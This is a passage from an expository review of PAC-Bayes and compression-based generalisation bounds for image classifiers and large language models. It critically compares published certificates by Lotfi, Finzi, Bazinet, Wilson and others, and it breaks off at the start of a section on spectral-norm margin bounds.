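Describing one network exactly can be wasteful, because many slightly different settings of the weights often work about as well. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, take advantage of this. They apply to a probability distribution $Q$ over networks instead of a single network. To classify an input, the randomised predictor draws a network from $Q$ and uses its answer. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version. For error rates, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every distribution $Q$ satisfies

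$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]\le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if $Q$ equals the prior $P$, and it grows as $Q$ concentrates on networks with low probability under $P$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one network $h$, the divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$ and the result is nearly the same as the weighted union bound. If $Q$ is spread evenly over 1,024 networks with 5,000-bit descriptions, the divergence is 4,990 bits, because the bound doesn't include the ten bits needed to pick one of those networks.

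With real-valued weights, this saving is essential. A single real-valued weight has probability zero under a continuous prior, which would make the penalty infinite. Suppose instead that the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, and that $Q$ gives the weight a mean $w$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The weight then adds

$$\ln\frac{s}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+w^2}{2s^2}-\frac12$$

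to the divergence. For $w=s$, this is equivalent to about 10 bits if the weight must be accurate to within a thousandth of $s$, but only 3.3 bits if a tenth of $s$ is good enough. A weight that has no effect on the output can keep its prior distribution and adds nothing. This is why a network with many weights need not have a large penalty.

People usually call $Q$ the posterior, but it doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule. The bound holds for every $Q$ at once, so we can choose $Q$ after seeing the data and by any method.

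### Priors that use some of the data

The prior must be independent of the examples we use to count training errors, but it may depend on anything else. We can therefore centre it on a network trained on the first part of the training set, as long as we compute the bound using only the second part and set $n$ to the size of that part. For the same reason, we can base the prior on a network trained on another dataset.

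Such priors produce much better certificates, but they also make it harder to tell what the PAC-Bayes bound contributes, because a network trained on half the images may already classify well. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 published certificates with data-dependent priors. For each one, it computed a plain test-set bound for the network at the centre of the prior, using the data not used for the prior as the test set. The plain bound was tighter in 13 cases. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the plain bound was 1.20% and the PAC-Bayes bound was 1.55%. For a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10, with 70% of the data used for the prior, the plain bound was 15.6% and the PAC-Bayes bound was 16.7%.

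### From two hidden units to ImageNet

In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana applied a PAC-Bayes bound to small neural networks. They trained networks with two hidden units on 100 examples of a synthetic problem and on 200 examples from ADULT, a dataset of census records. For each weight, they searched for the amount of normally distributed noise that would reduce the training accuracy by a fixed amount, either 5% or 1%. They then scaled all the noise down until the whole network lost only that much accuracy, and used the resulting distribution as $Q$.

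The bounds for these noisy networks were non-vacuous and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best available bound for ordinary networks. They also tracked overfitting to some extent. On both problems the bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the synthetic problem and 18,000 on ADULT. The method needs only a trained network, so it works with any optimiser.

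Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy revived the approach in 2017 for networks with far more weights than training examples. They started from a solution found by SGD and adjusted $Q$ to minimise the bound itself, looking for a large region of weights with low loss. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the resulting bounds were the first non-vacuous ones for deep randomised networks. The best bound guaranteed an error of at most 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST, where guessing gives 50%.

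In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues calculated bounds from the file sizes of compressed networks. They removed many of a network's weights, rounded the rest and compressed the result, and they used noise to save some bits. Their ImageNet network took up 358 kilobytes and had an error bound of 96.5%. That is barely better than the 99.9% error from guessing among 1,000 classes, but it isn't vacuous. The bound was 46% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10.

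Lotfi and colleagues obtained much smaller files by changing what training adjusts. Their method has four steps.

1. Choose random starting weights $\theta_0$ and a random matrix $A$ before seeing the data. If the network has $D$ weights, $A$ has $D$ rows and a much smaller number $d$ of columns.
2. Train only a vector $w$ of $d$ numbers, and set the network's weights to $\theta_0+Aw$.
3. Round each entry of $w$ to one of a few levels, and train the levels and the entries together.
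4. Store the rounded entries with a code that uses fewer bits for common levels.

The file does not need to contain $\theta_0$ or $A$, because they were fixed in advance. If $d$ is 1,000, there are seven levels and each entry takes 2.5 bits on average, the entries take about 2,500 bits and the list of levels with their frequencies takes another 182, even if the network has millions of weights. Lotfi and colleagues try many values of $d$ and of the other settings, and add a few bits to the description to record the choice.

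Lotfi and colleagues' best MNIST network fits in 0.38 kilobytes, compared with 6.23 for Zhou and colleagues' network, and its error bound is 11.6%. The simple formula would give a penalty of about 0.13 for this file size, on top of the training error, but they use a tighter PAC-Bayes bound by Olivier Catoni. With priors chosen without using the training data, they also obtained bounds of 58.2% on CIFAR-10, 94.6% on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and about 94% on ImageNet. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet reduced the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1%. A prior trained on part of the CIFAR-10 data reduced it to 16.6%.

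The bounds also reflect some differences between datasets and architectures. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network compressed further and had the better bound. When the researchers shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutions exploit, the convolutional network had the worse bound. With shuffled labels, both networks had bounds of 100% at every value of $d$.

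Using SGD or gradient descent on the full training set made little difference to the bounds. On MNIST they were 11.6% with SGD and 11.2% with full-batch gradient descent, and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 they were 74.7% and 75.3%.

### Certificates for the network people actually use

Lotfi and colleagues' bounds apply to the compressed network, while Langford and Caruana's apply to a noisy one. People normally deploy neither. Bazinet and colleagues extend a bound from a simpler surrogate $h$ to the original network $f$. The original can make a mistake only where the surrogate makes one or where the two disagree, so

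$$R(f)\le R(h)+\Pr[f(x)\ne h(x)].$$

Estimating the disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels, so the data are easier to collect than a test set. Neither the training of $f$ nor its architecture matters.

Compression still gives fairly loose bounds. For CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 surrogate on half the training set, then adjusted it with a compressed add-on of about 30 bytes. The surrogate's bound was 20.2%. Allowing for disagreement between the two networks raised this to 35.1% for the original ResNet-18, which had a test error of 5.8%. Even after an extensive search over settings, the add-ons that gave the best bounds improved the pre-trained network only marginally, if at all. Their tightest bounds, 1.8% on MNIST and 17.4% on CIFAR-10, used surrogates trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest, so the bound on the surrogate's error is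 a hold-out bound with no complexity term.

*Escaping Parameter Space* does without description lengths altogether. The method divides the training data into five parts and trains a new network with each part left out. The certificate adds up three error rates, each with a margin for sampling error:

- how often a nearest-neighbour classifier on the new network's last hidden layer mislabels the omitted examples;
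- how often that classifier disagrees with the new network;
- how often the new network disagrees with the original one on unlabelled images.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. The certificate was 12.4%, and the test error was 4.3%. For the ResNet-18, the certificate in the detailed results is 13.0%, 8.3 points above the test error, although the paper's abstract lists the gap as 8.0 points.

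The table compares these certificates. The figures are upper bounds on the error in per cent, and a dash means that the paper gives no comparable result.

| Bound | Network it covers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | compressed | 46 | 100 | 100 | 96.5 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, prior fixed before the data | compressed | 11.6 | 58.2 | 94.6 | about 94 |
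| Lotfi and colleagues, prior trained on part of the data | compressed | 1.4 | 16.6 | 44.4 | 40.9 |
| Bazinet and colleagues, compressed surrogate | original | 3.5 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Bazinet and colleagues, surrogate trained on a random subset | original | 1.8 | 17.4 | – | – |
| *Escaping Parameter Space* | original | 2.6 | 12.4 | 44.6 | – |

Every bound below 10% on MNIST or below 50% on CIFAR-10 uses held-out data, either to build the prior or to test a classifier. These bounds hold for any training procedure, but short descriptions contribute little to them. The best bounds from description length alone are 11.6% on MNIST and 58.2% on CIFAR-10.

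### Wilson's argument

Wilson argues that bounds of this type already explain why overparameterised networks generalise, and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". A designer worried about overfitting can restrict the hypothesis class, for instance by fitting only straight lines or parabolas. Wilson's argument starts from the alternative of a soft inductive bias, which keeps a very flexible class but favours its simple members.

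Wilson's main example is a polynomial of high degree, fitted with a penalty

$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1,$$

where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$. The penalty grows quickly with the degree of the term. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit uses almost nothing but the first two terms. If the data are pure noise, it uses the higher terms and passes through every point. The class can fit anything, and yet the fit to structured data is simple. In tests on three regression problems, a polynomial of degree 15 with such a penalty did as well as or better than unpenalised polynomials of degrees 2 and 15 for all sizes of training set.

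Zhang and colleagues found that neural networks can fit random labels but predict well when trained on true ones. Wilson points out that Gaussian processes, a much older kind of model, behave this way too. They can fit CIFAR-10 perfectly with some of its labels altered, and their predictions get steadily worse as more are altered.

The weighted union bound can account for this, but Rademacher complexity and VC dimension cannot. Wilson's method is to train a network with any optimiser, measure its training error and compressed file size, and put both into the formula for the bound. The bound also answers Zhang and colleagues' request for a precise measure under which enormous models are simple. In Wilson's view, that measure is Kolmogorov complexity, and the theory was already decades old when they made the request.

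The logical part of this argument is sound. A large class does not prevent a useful guarantee, and fitting random labels is no evidence that a network will do badly on real ones. The bounds pass the random-label test in theory and in Lotfi and colleagues' experiments.

The empirical evidence is weaker than Wilson suggests. To show how tight the bounds can be, Wilson cites Lotfi and colleagues' bound of 16.6% on the error for CIFAR-10. That bound uses a prior trained on part of the data, and Lotfi and colleagues argue that such bounds do not explain the learning that went into the prior. With a prior fixed in advance, their bound is 58.2%.

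Wilson also cites the same paper for bounds that become tighter as networks grow. Lotfi and colleagues report that their bounds follow double descent, in which the test error rises and then falls again as a network grows. But they list as a limitation that their bounds generally give better guarantees for models with fewer parameters, although larger models tend to generalise better. Wilson gives further evidence from language models, where the bounds behave differently.

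### Does the bound describe the right network?

Lotfi and colleagues train a network in a small subspace, round the result, and guarantee that its error on CIFAR-10 is at most 58.2%. A CIFAR-10 network trained in the usual way fits every training image and misclassifies about 5% of new ones. The guarantee is for a different network, so it doesn't explain that performance, even if both networks have the same architecture. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that how to relate the two networks is an open question.

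The weighted union bound requires no noise or special training, and Wilson stresses that it covers ordinary deterministic networks. But the compressed file must reproduce the network whose error is being bounded. If compression changes some of the predictions, the guarantee applies to the changed network. The method of Bazinet and colleagues gives a guarantee for the original network, though in the CIFAR-10 example the result is about 15 percentage points worse.

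*Escaping Parameter Space* reports that adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of a ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%. A nearest-neighbour classifier using the same noisy network's last hidden layer still reached 84%. Most of what the network had learned about the images survived, but its final linear layer could no longer use it well. A PAC-Bayes bound for noisy weights includes the final layer's errors, which may partly explain why such bounds are loose.

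### Which term does the work?

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, split Lotfi and colleagues' bounds into their two terms and computed each term for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at different training set sizes. They report two problems.

The first concerns the rounded network's large training error, which rises as the training set grows until it is close to that network's test error. Modern networks normally have almost no training error, so Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound mostly measures the quality of the compression, not the mechanism by which the original network generalises.

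Lotfi and colleagues' own ImageNet result supports the same conclusion. Their compressed network takes up 46.3 kilobytes. For a network of that size and 1.28 million images, the simple formula gives a penalty of about 32 percentage points. The bound is about 94%, so most of it must come from mistakes on the training images.

The other problem is that the divergence barely changes as the training set grows, for both datasets and for different values of $d$. Zhang and Louis argue that a complexity measure should reflect how the task's difficulty changes with the amount of data, which the divergence does not do.

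This second criticism seems less damaging. With $d$ and the number of levels fixed, only the frequencies of the levels can change the file size, so one would expect the divergence to be nearly constant. The penalty still falls as the training set grows, because the formula divides the divergence by $n$. Differences in difficulty can appear in the training error instead, since a file of fixed size fits hard data less well. Lotfi and colleagues also choose $d$ separately for each dataset to balance the two terms.

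The finding about training error is harder to answer. A network described in 3,000 bits cannot memorise 60,000 labels that contain 199,000 bits. Although it has many weights, it is a small model in terms of information, and its training and test errors are close, as classical theory predicts for small models. The bound explains why this small model generalises, but it explains less about a network that fits every training image and still predicts well, the case that Zhang and colleagues found puzzling.

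### Why are the descriptions short?

Even a tight compression bound would not explain why training finds compressible solutions. Picard-Weibel and colleagues make this point precise by proving that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds in the literature, the best value any $Q$ can achieve depends only on how the training error is distributed among networks drawn from the prior. If random and true labels gave the same distribution, the best bound would be the same for both.

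A good certificate therefore needs a prior that gives enough weight to networks with low training error. With 60,000 examples and 96.5% confidence, Catoni's bound can guarantee 1.5% only if the prior gives a weight of about $5.3\times10^{-11}$ to networks with a training error below 1%. This weight corresponds to a description of only 34 bits.

The required weight is tiny, but it is hard to reach without knowing something about the task. Picard-Weibel and colleagues imagine a prior that always sorts the MNIST digits perfectly into ten groups and then assigns the ten labels to the groups at random. It gets the labels right with probability $2.8\times10^{-7}$, which is enough. If the prior instead sorts the images into twenty groups, each containing only one kind of digit, and labels each group at random, the probability of an error below 1.65% is $1.9\times10^{-20}$, far too small. They note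 that tighter PAC-Bayes bounds would require less prior weight, although the best value of the bound would still depend only on the training errors under the prior.

They accept that Lotfi and colleagues' prior gives useful weight to good networks without depending on the data, but they credit the idea of compression for this, not PAC-Bayes theory. That seems fair, because the theorem gives a guarantee for any network with a short description and a low training error. Experiments showed that good image classifiers with short descriptions exist, which is a discovery about images and architectures.

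Wilson offers a partial explanation of why training finds networks with short descriptions. As a network gets larger, flat solutions, whose weights can change considerably without raising the loss, take up a growing share of the space of possible weights. This makes them easier to find, and they compress well because their weights need little precision. On this account, the preference for simplicity comes mostly from the architecture, and SGD needs no special bias. Researchers can test this claim, for instance by drawing weights at random, and Valle-Pérez and Louis base a bound on the probability that random weights fit the training data. However, Wilson says it is still an open question why larger models have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions.

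A short description is sufficient for generalisation but not necessary. Lotfi and colleagues do not claim that a network must be compressible to generalise, and they doubt that their method finds descriptions close to the shortest possible. A loose bound may therefore mean either that the network has no short description or only that nobody has found one.

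## Bounds for language models

Image classifiers usually have many more weights than training images, so description-length bounds become useful for them only after heavy compression. Large language models often have fewer weights than training examples, if we count every token that a model learns to predict as one example. A bound can then be useful even if the model's description is much longer. But text creates two new problems, because the usual loss has no upper limit and neighbouring examples depend on each other.

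A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. A language model uses the preceding tokens, called the context, to assign a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In base 2, a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms, whose unit, the nat, is about 1.44 bits. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of $\log_2 50{,}257\approx 15.62$ bits. A bound on GPT-2's average loss is vacuous if it is no lower than that.

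### Counting every quantised network

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model usually reads each text only once. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, study models with about 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Suppose we quantise such a network, rounding each of its $N$ weights to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits. There are at most $2^{4N}$ networks of this kind. If we pretend that the $20N$ tokens are independent and ignore the tiny confidence term, the finite-class bound has a penalty of

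$$\sqrt{\frac{4N\ln 2}{2\times 20N}}\approx 0.26$$

times the range of the loss. $N$ cancels, so the penalty is the same for a billion weights as for a trillion.

If we score a model only on whether its most likely token is correct, the loss has a range of 1. A training error of 60% then guarantees a population error of at most 86%, while random guessing is wrong more than 99.99% of the time. For the log loss, a range of about 19 bits is realistic if we limit the worst case, and the penalty is then about 5 bits. Adding this to a typical training loss of about 3 bits gives a bound of about 8 bits, roughly half the loss from random guessing.

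This is the same kind of bound that gave 13.6 for a million-weight network on MNIST, and it still treats every network in the class alike. The improvement comes from the amount of data. Twenty random tokens contain about 312 bits, of which a 4-bit weight can store only 4 and a 32-bit weight only about a tenth. These networks cannot fit random text, so the argument from random labels does not apply to them, and their generalisation is less puzzling than an image classifier's.

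The calculation leaves out several things. The guarantee covers only the rounded network, whose training loss is usually higher than the original's. Repeated text adds no new examples, so the ratio has to count distinct tokens. Many open models train on more than 20 tokens per weight, which makes the penalty smaller. The loss also has no upper limit and tokens depend on each other. These two problems are more serious because they require changes to the theorem.

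### Limiting the worst loss

If a model gives zero probability to a token that then occurs, its loss is infinite, and Hoeffding's inequality applies only to quantities with a limited range. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, solve this by mixing the model's probabilities $p_\theta$ with random guessing over the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary:

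$$p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i})=(1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

Every token now has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, and the loss varies by at most $\log_2(1+(1-\alpha)V/\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and GPT-2's vocabulary, this range is about 18.8 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss on any token. A larger $\alpha$ narrows the range but raises the training loss. Lotfi and colleagues choose the best $\alpha$ after training and count it as part of the model's description.

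### Whole documents as examples

The 2023 study handles the dependence between tokens by treating each document as one example, whose loss is the average over its tokens. Documents drawn independently satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but there are far fewer documents than tokens. Finzi and colleagues point out that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Counting documents therefore makes extreme compression necessary again.

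Lotfi and colleagues extended the subspace training they had used for images to language models. They built on LoRA, which represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices with far fewer entries than the original. Their version, SubLoRA, generates those entries from an even shorter trained vector, as their earlier method did for all the weights.

For the GPT-2 architecture with 124 million weights, trained on about 9 billion tokens of web text, the bound was 12.12 bits. LoRA alone gave 13.09 bits, and a model trained without either restriction gave 70.76. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, but the model with the 12.12-bit bound performs poorly. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the unrestricted model, and it often writes ungrammatical sentences.

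Lotfi and colleagues also reported that larger models had better bounds, and took this as evidence against the view that large models merely get better at repeating their training data. This evidence is weak, because the bounds for models with 354 to 849 million weights ranged from 11.95 to 12.10 bits, at most 0.17 bits better than the smallest model's, and the bounds on the share of wrong tokens showed no clear trend. The researchers tuned the larger models less thoroughly, so better bounds may exist. Shuffling the tokens within each training sequence made the bounds worse, which is more convincing evidence because this should happen if the models had learned something from word order.

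### Single tokens as examples

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count tokens as data points even though they depend on each other. For a fixed model $h$, let $Z_i$ be the model's expected loss on token $i$, given the true probabilities of what could come next, minus its actual loss. The expected value of $Z_i$ given all the earlier tokens is always zero. A gambler's winnings in a series of fair games behave the same way. The stakes may depend on earlier results, but each game's expected gain is zero.

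A running total of this kind is a martingale. Azuma's inequality limits how far it can drift, and for differences with a limited range it gives the same formula as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent ones. The weighted union bound then extends the result from one fixed model to the whole class. With $m$ tokens and a loss of range $\Delta$, every $h$ satisfies

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\middle|\,x_{<i}\right]\le \hat R(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

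where $\hat R(h)$ is the average training loss.

The left-hand side measures the loss on contexts from the training data, with a new next token drawn for each, so it differs from the population loss. A model that did well on those contexts and badly on all others could satisfy the inequality. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different tokens could follow most contexts, so a model can't succeed just by repeating the tokens it saw. In some applications, the training contexts are also the ones that matter. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and ask which changes are plausible. For a 94-million-weight model of antibody sequences, the bound was 1.62 bits, against 4.86 for guessing.

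With so many more examples, ordinary quantisation after training compresses the model enough, without any change to pretraining. The table compares the bounds from the two studies.

| Study | Certified model | Weights | Bound, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2023, documents | GPT-2 trained with SubLoRA | 124 million | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| | | 849 million | 12.01 | 15.62 |
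| Lotfi and colleagues, 2024, tokens | quantised GPT-2 | 124 million | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| | | 355 million | 8.50 | 15.62 |
| | | 774 million | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| | LLaMA2 at 2 bits per weight | 7 billion | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| | | 13 billion | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| | | 70 billion | 6.39 | 14.97 |

LLaMA2 is a family of models from Meta. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for these models on Amber, a public dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. They do not know what text Meta used for training, but the inequality holds for every model in the class, however it was trained.

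The token bounds get worse as models get larger, even though larger models predict text better, because a larger model has fewer training tokens per weight. At 2 bits per weight and 1.2 trillion tokens, the penalty is about 0.06 times the range for 7 billion weights and 0.20 times the range for 70 billion. With a range of 18 bits, the larger model's penalty is about 2.5 bits higher, which is more than the reduction in its training loss.

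Lotfi and colleagues tested whether a much simpler model could achieve the same bound. They used Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of what followed the last few tokens. The best Markov chain bound was 10.5 bits, with only one token of context, because longer contexts require storing too many counts. A quantised GPT-2 reached 9.0 bits with two tokens of context, 7.9 with four and 7.6 with 1,024, so its bound reflects more than word-pair statistics. But nearly all of the improvement comes from the first four tokens of context, and the bound reveals little about how well GPT-2 uses a whole page.

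### Does the gap shrink with scale?

Finzi and colleagues let the data grow along with the model, as developers usually do. They also replace Azuma's inequality with a more sensitive one. Azuma's inequality allows for losses that swing across their whole range, but most losses lie fairly close to the average that the model's own probabilities imply. The new bound measures the typical distance between the two, called the loss variation $\Sigma$. For $D$ tokens and $b$ bits per weight, the quantised and smoothed model's loss exceeds the original model's training loss by at most

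$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{C}+\sqrt{2C}+\text{quantisation gap},\qquad C\approx\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2,$$

where the quantisation gap is the rise in training loss caused by rounding. As in the 2024 study, the guarantee covers new tokens in old contexts.

Finzi and colleagues work through an example with 3 bits per weight, 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000. $C$ is then about 1/9, and the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, which add up to a penalty of about 1.8. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8. Guessing would give a loss of about 11, so the bound is far from vacuous. The simple square-root formula would give a penalty of about 3 nats. The new penalty is smaller because its main term is proportional to $C$ instead of $\sqrt C$.

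Two of the four terms shrink as models grow. Finzi and colleagues measured them on the Pythia models, whose training data and intermediate snapshots are public, using snapshots trained on about 20 tokens per weight. At 4 bits per weight, the loss variation fell roughly as $0.27+8337N^{-0.54}$, and the quantisation gap fell too. They excluded the largest model, with 12 billion weights, because it failed to quantise properly. However, these terms contribute only a fraction of a nat. The two largest terms, $C\ln V$ and $\sqrt{2C}$, stay constant if the numbers of bits and tokens per weight are fixed.

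For the whole gap to keep shrinking, larger models must contain less information per training token. To estimate that information, Finzi and colleagues imagine a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes the first token using the model's probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train their models on it. They repeat this with each token until the receiver has the whole dataset and the trained model. The length of the message is the sum of the losses during training. Encoding the same data with the trained model would take fewer bits, and the difference is an estimate of how much information the model contains.

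In practice, the training loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of data, $D$. If the reducible part falls as $D^{-\beta}$, the estimated information grows only as $D^{1-\beta}$. With a published value of $\beta=0.37$, ten times as much data gives about 4.3 times as much information, so the information per token falls by more than half. In the Pythia measurements, the estimate also grew more slowly than the number of weights. But for these models it is larger than the plain count of 4 bits per weight, and it should fall below that count only at around 20 to 30 billion weights.

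This argument is weaker than the theorem. A strict upper limit on the model's information would require subtracting the length of the shortest possible encoding of the data given the finished model. The code based on the model's own probabilities may be longer, so subtracting its length can underestimate the information. Finzi and colleagues call this step an estimate. They also take the power law from experiments, so the argument doesn't explain why the model gains information so slowly during training.

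The estimate also depends directly on the training procedure, although the theorem holds for any procedure. The message in effect records the training run, so a method that learned more slowly would have a longer message. Wilson cites this work as evidence that description-length bounds are consistent with the observed scaling of language models. The work does support consistency, but only a small part of the shrinkage follows from the theorem and measured terms alone.

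### Prompts and fine-tuning

After pretraining, people adapt a model to particular tasks, often with far fewer examples than the model has weights. A bound can treat the pretrained model as fixed and count only the information that adaptation adds. Like any prior learned from other data, the pretrained model must not depend on the examples used in the bound. This is hard to check when those examples come from public datasets.

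A language model can be adapted to a task with as little as a one-sentence prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) bounds the error of a text prompt that instructs Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to recognise hate speech. The prior weight of a prompt is the probability that a language model assigns to its text, so natural wording adds little to the bound. Earlier work by Victor Akinwande and colleagues used such priors to get bounds within a few percentage points of the test error, but with thousands of examples, whereas Madras and colleagues had only 150 to 300.

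Madras and colleagues got their best result with the prompt "Is this hate speech?" and a prior that already included a description of the task. The bound on the error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and the test error was 11.2%. For a yes-or-no question, that bound is barely better than guessing, and they accept that it may be too loose to use. A test set of 160 examples would have had a margin of about 8.5 points. A longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, had a vacuous bound of 163%.

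Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certify a model after a more substantial kind of training. The model generates answers, a program checks them, and training makes correct answers more likely. They certify an adapter, a small set of adjustments to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights. The adapter has 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels, and takes between 3,426 and 7,987 bits to encode.

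Zhu and colleagues first train a much larger adapter, the teacher, and then train the small one to imitate it. Only the small adapter's description counts towards the bound. The model samples each token, so its answers are random. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the random numbers used for sampling as a second input, drawn independently of the model, which makes the answer a fixed function of the question and those numbers.

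The result is a lower limit on accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. It lies 6 to 11 percentage points below the adapted model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The small adapter keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, so the certified model is close to one people would want to use.

However, most of this tightness comes from unused data. In the formula, the training set size is between about 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts, but each of the two training stages ran for 200 steps of 64 prompts, so neither used more than 12,800. Nearly all the prompts in the bound could have served as a test set. Testing on 4,096 of them would have given a margin of about 2 points without requiring a small adapter.

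### Counting internal features

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, replace the description of the weights with a count of features inside the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the model's internal signals by combining a few features from a large dictionary. They freeze both networks and choose a pool of features that covers nearly everything active on ordinary text. The hypothesis class contains one predictor for each possible pool, and the bound adds a term for the difference between the original model and its approximation.

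On 70,000 held-out sequences, the bound for GPT-2 was 14.84 bits. The measured loss of the approximation was 7.37 bits, and the loss from guessing was 15.62. For Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, the bound was 13.60 bits, the measured loss 6.43 and the loss from guessing 17.97. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound, but they defend theirs as an explanation because it links generalisation to the sparsity of the features.

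The numbers give that explanation little support. Gemma-2B's pool contains 16,001 of the dictionary's 16,384 features, so the restriction to a pool hardly simplifies anything. The complexity term is large, at about 6.5 bits, mainly because the paper uses a loose formula for the number of possible pools. Specifying which 383 features to leave out takes much less information, so a more careful count would reduce the term to about 2.2 bits.

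### From next-token loss to new tasks

The pretraining bounds are too loose to separate weak models from strong ones. The smallest and largest GPT-2 models differ in loss by only about 0.76 nats per word on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. But accuracy rises from 46% to 63% between the same two models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The 1.8-nat gap in the example from Finzi and colleagues is more than twice that difference in loss.

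Lotfi and colleagues estimated the expected loss on new tokens in old contexts for four sizes of GPT-2, using LLaMA2-7B in place of the true distribution of text. This estimate had a correlation of 97.9% with average accuracy on other language tasks. But with only four models, almost any measure that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy. The correlation also concerns the expected loss rather than the bound on it, and the bound got worse with size for the GPT-2 models they certified.

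Knowing a model's exact next-token loss would still leave most questions about its usefulness unanswered. Meta fine-tuned versions of LLaMA2 for conversation, but this made them worse at predicting ordinary text, so their bounds are worse than those of the original models. An average over web text also gives little weight to rare material such as hard mathematics. A guarantee for web text would not automatically cover the model's own long answers, where an early mistake changes the context for everything after it.

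The available guarantees about performance on a new kind of task come from testing on that task. Zhu and colleagues evaluated each of their four adapted models on the other three areas. The lower limit on accuracy was above the original model's accuracy in nine of the twelve combinations. Each limit required problems with checkable answers from the new area and did not depend on the length of the adapter's description.

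## Whether norms, margins and flatness track test error

Description length is one way to make a bound depend on the trained network. After the random-label experiment, many researchers tried another way, which was to compute bounds from the trained weights. They used the size of the weights, how far the weights had moved from their starting values, how confidently the network classified its training examples, and how much the weights could change before the network made mistakes. These bounds hold for any training procedure. Their values are usually far above 1, so they rarely give a useful guarantee, but they could still track the population error.

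### Margins and spectral norms

A classifier for ten classes outputs ten scores and picks the class with the highest score. Its margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest of the other scores. If the correct class scores 7 and the next highest scores 4, the margin is 3. A negative margin means the classifier picked the wrong class.

The raw margin means little by itself, because multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies every margin by 10 without changing any prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* therefore stresses that a valid bound needs a normalised margin. If a bound depended only on the raw margin, we could make it as small as we liked by scaling up the weights, even for a network that had memorised random labels.

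The usual remedy is to divide the margin by an upper bound on how much the network can amplify a change to its input. The spectral norm of a matrix $A$, written $\|A\|_\sigma$, is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. ReLU activations never amplify a change, so the network can amplify a change to its input by at most the product of its layers' spectral norms.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turned this idea into a theorem. For a ReLU network $h$ with weight matrices $A_1,\dots,A_L$, they define the spectral complexity

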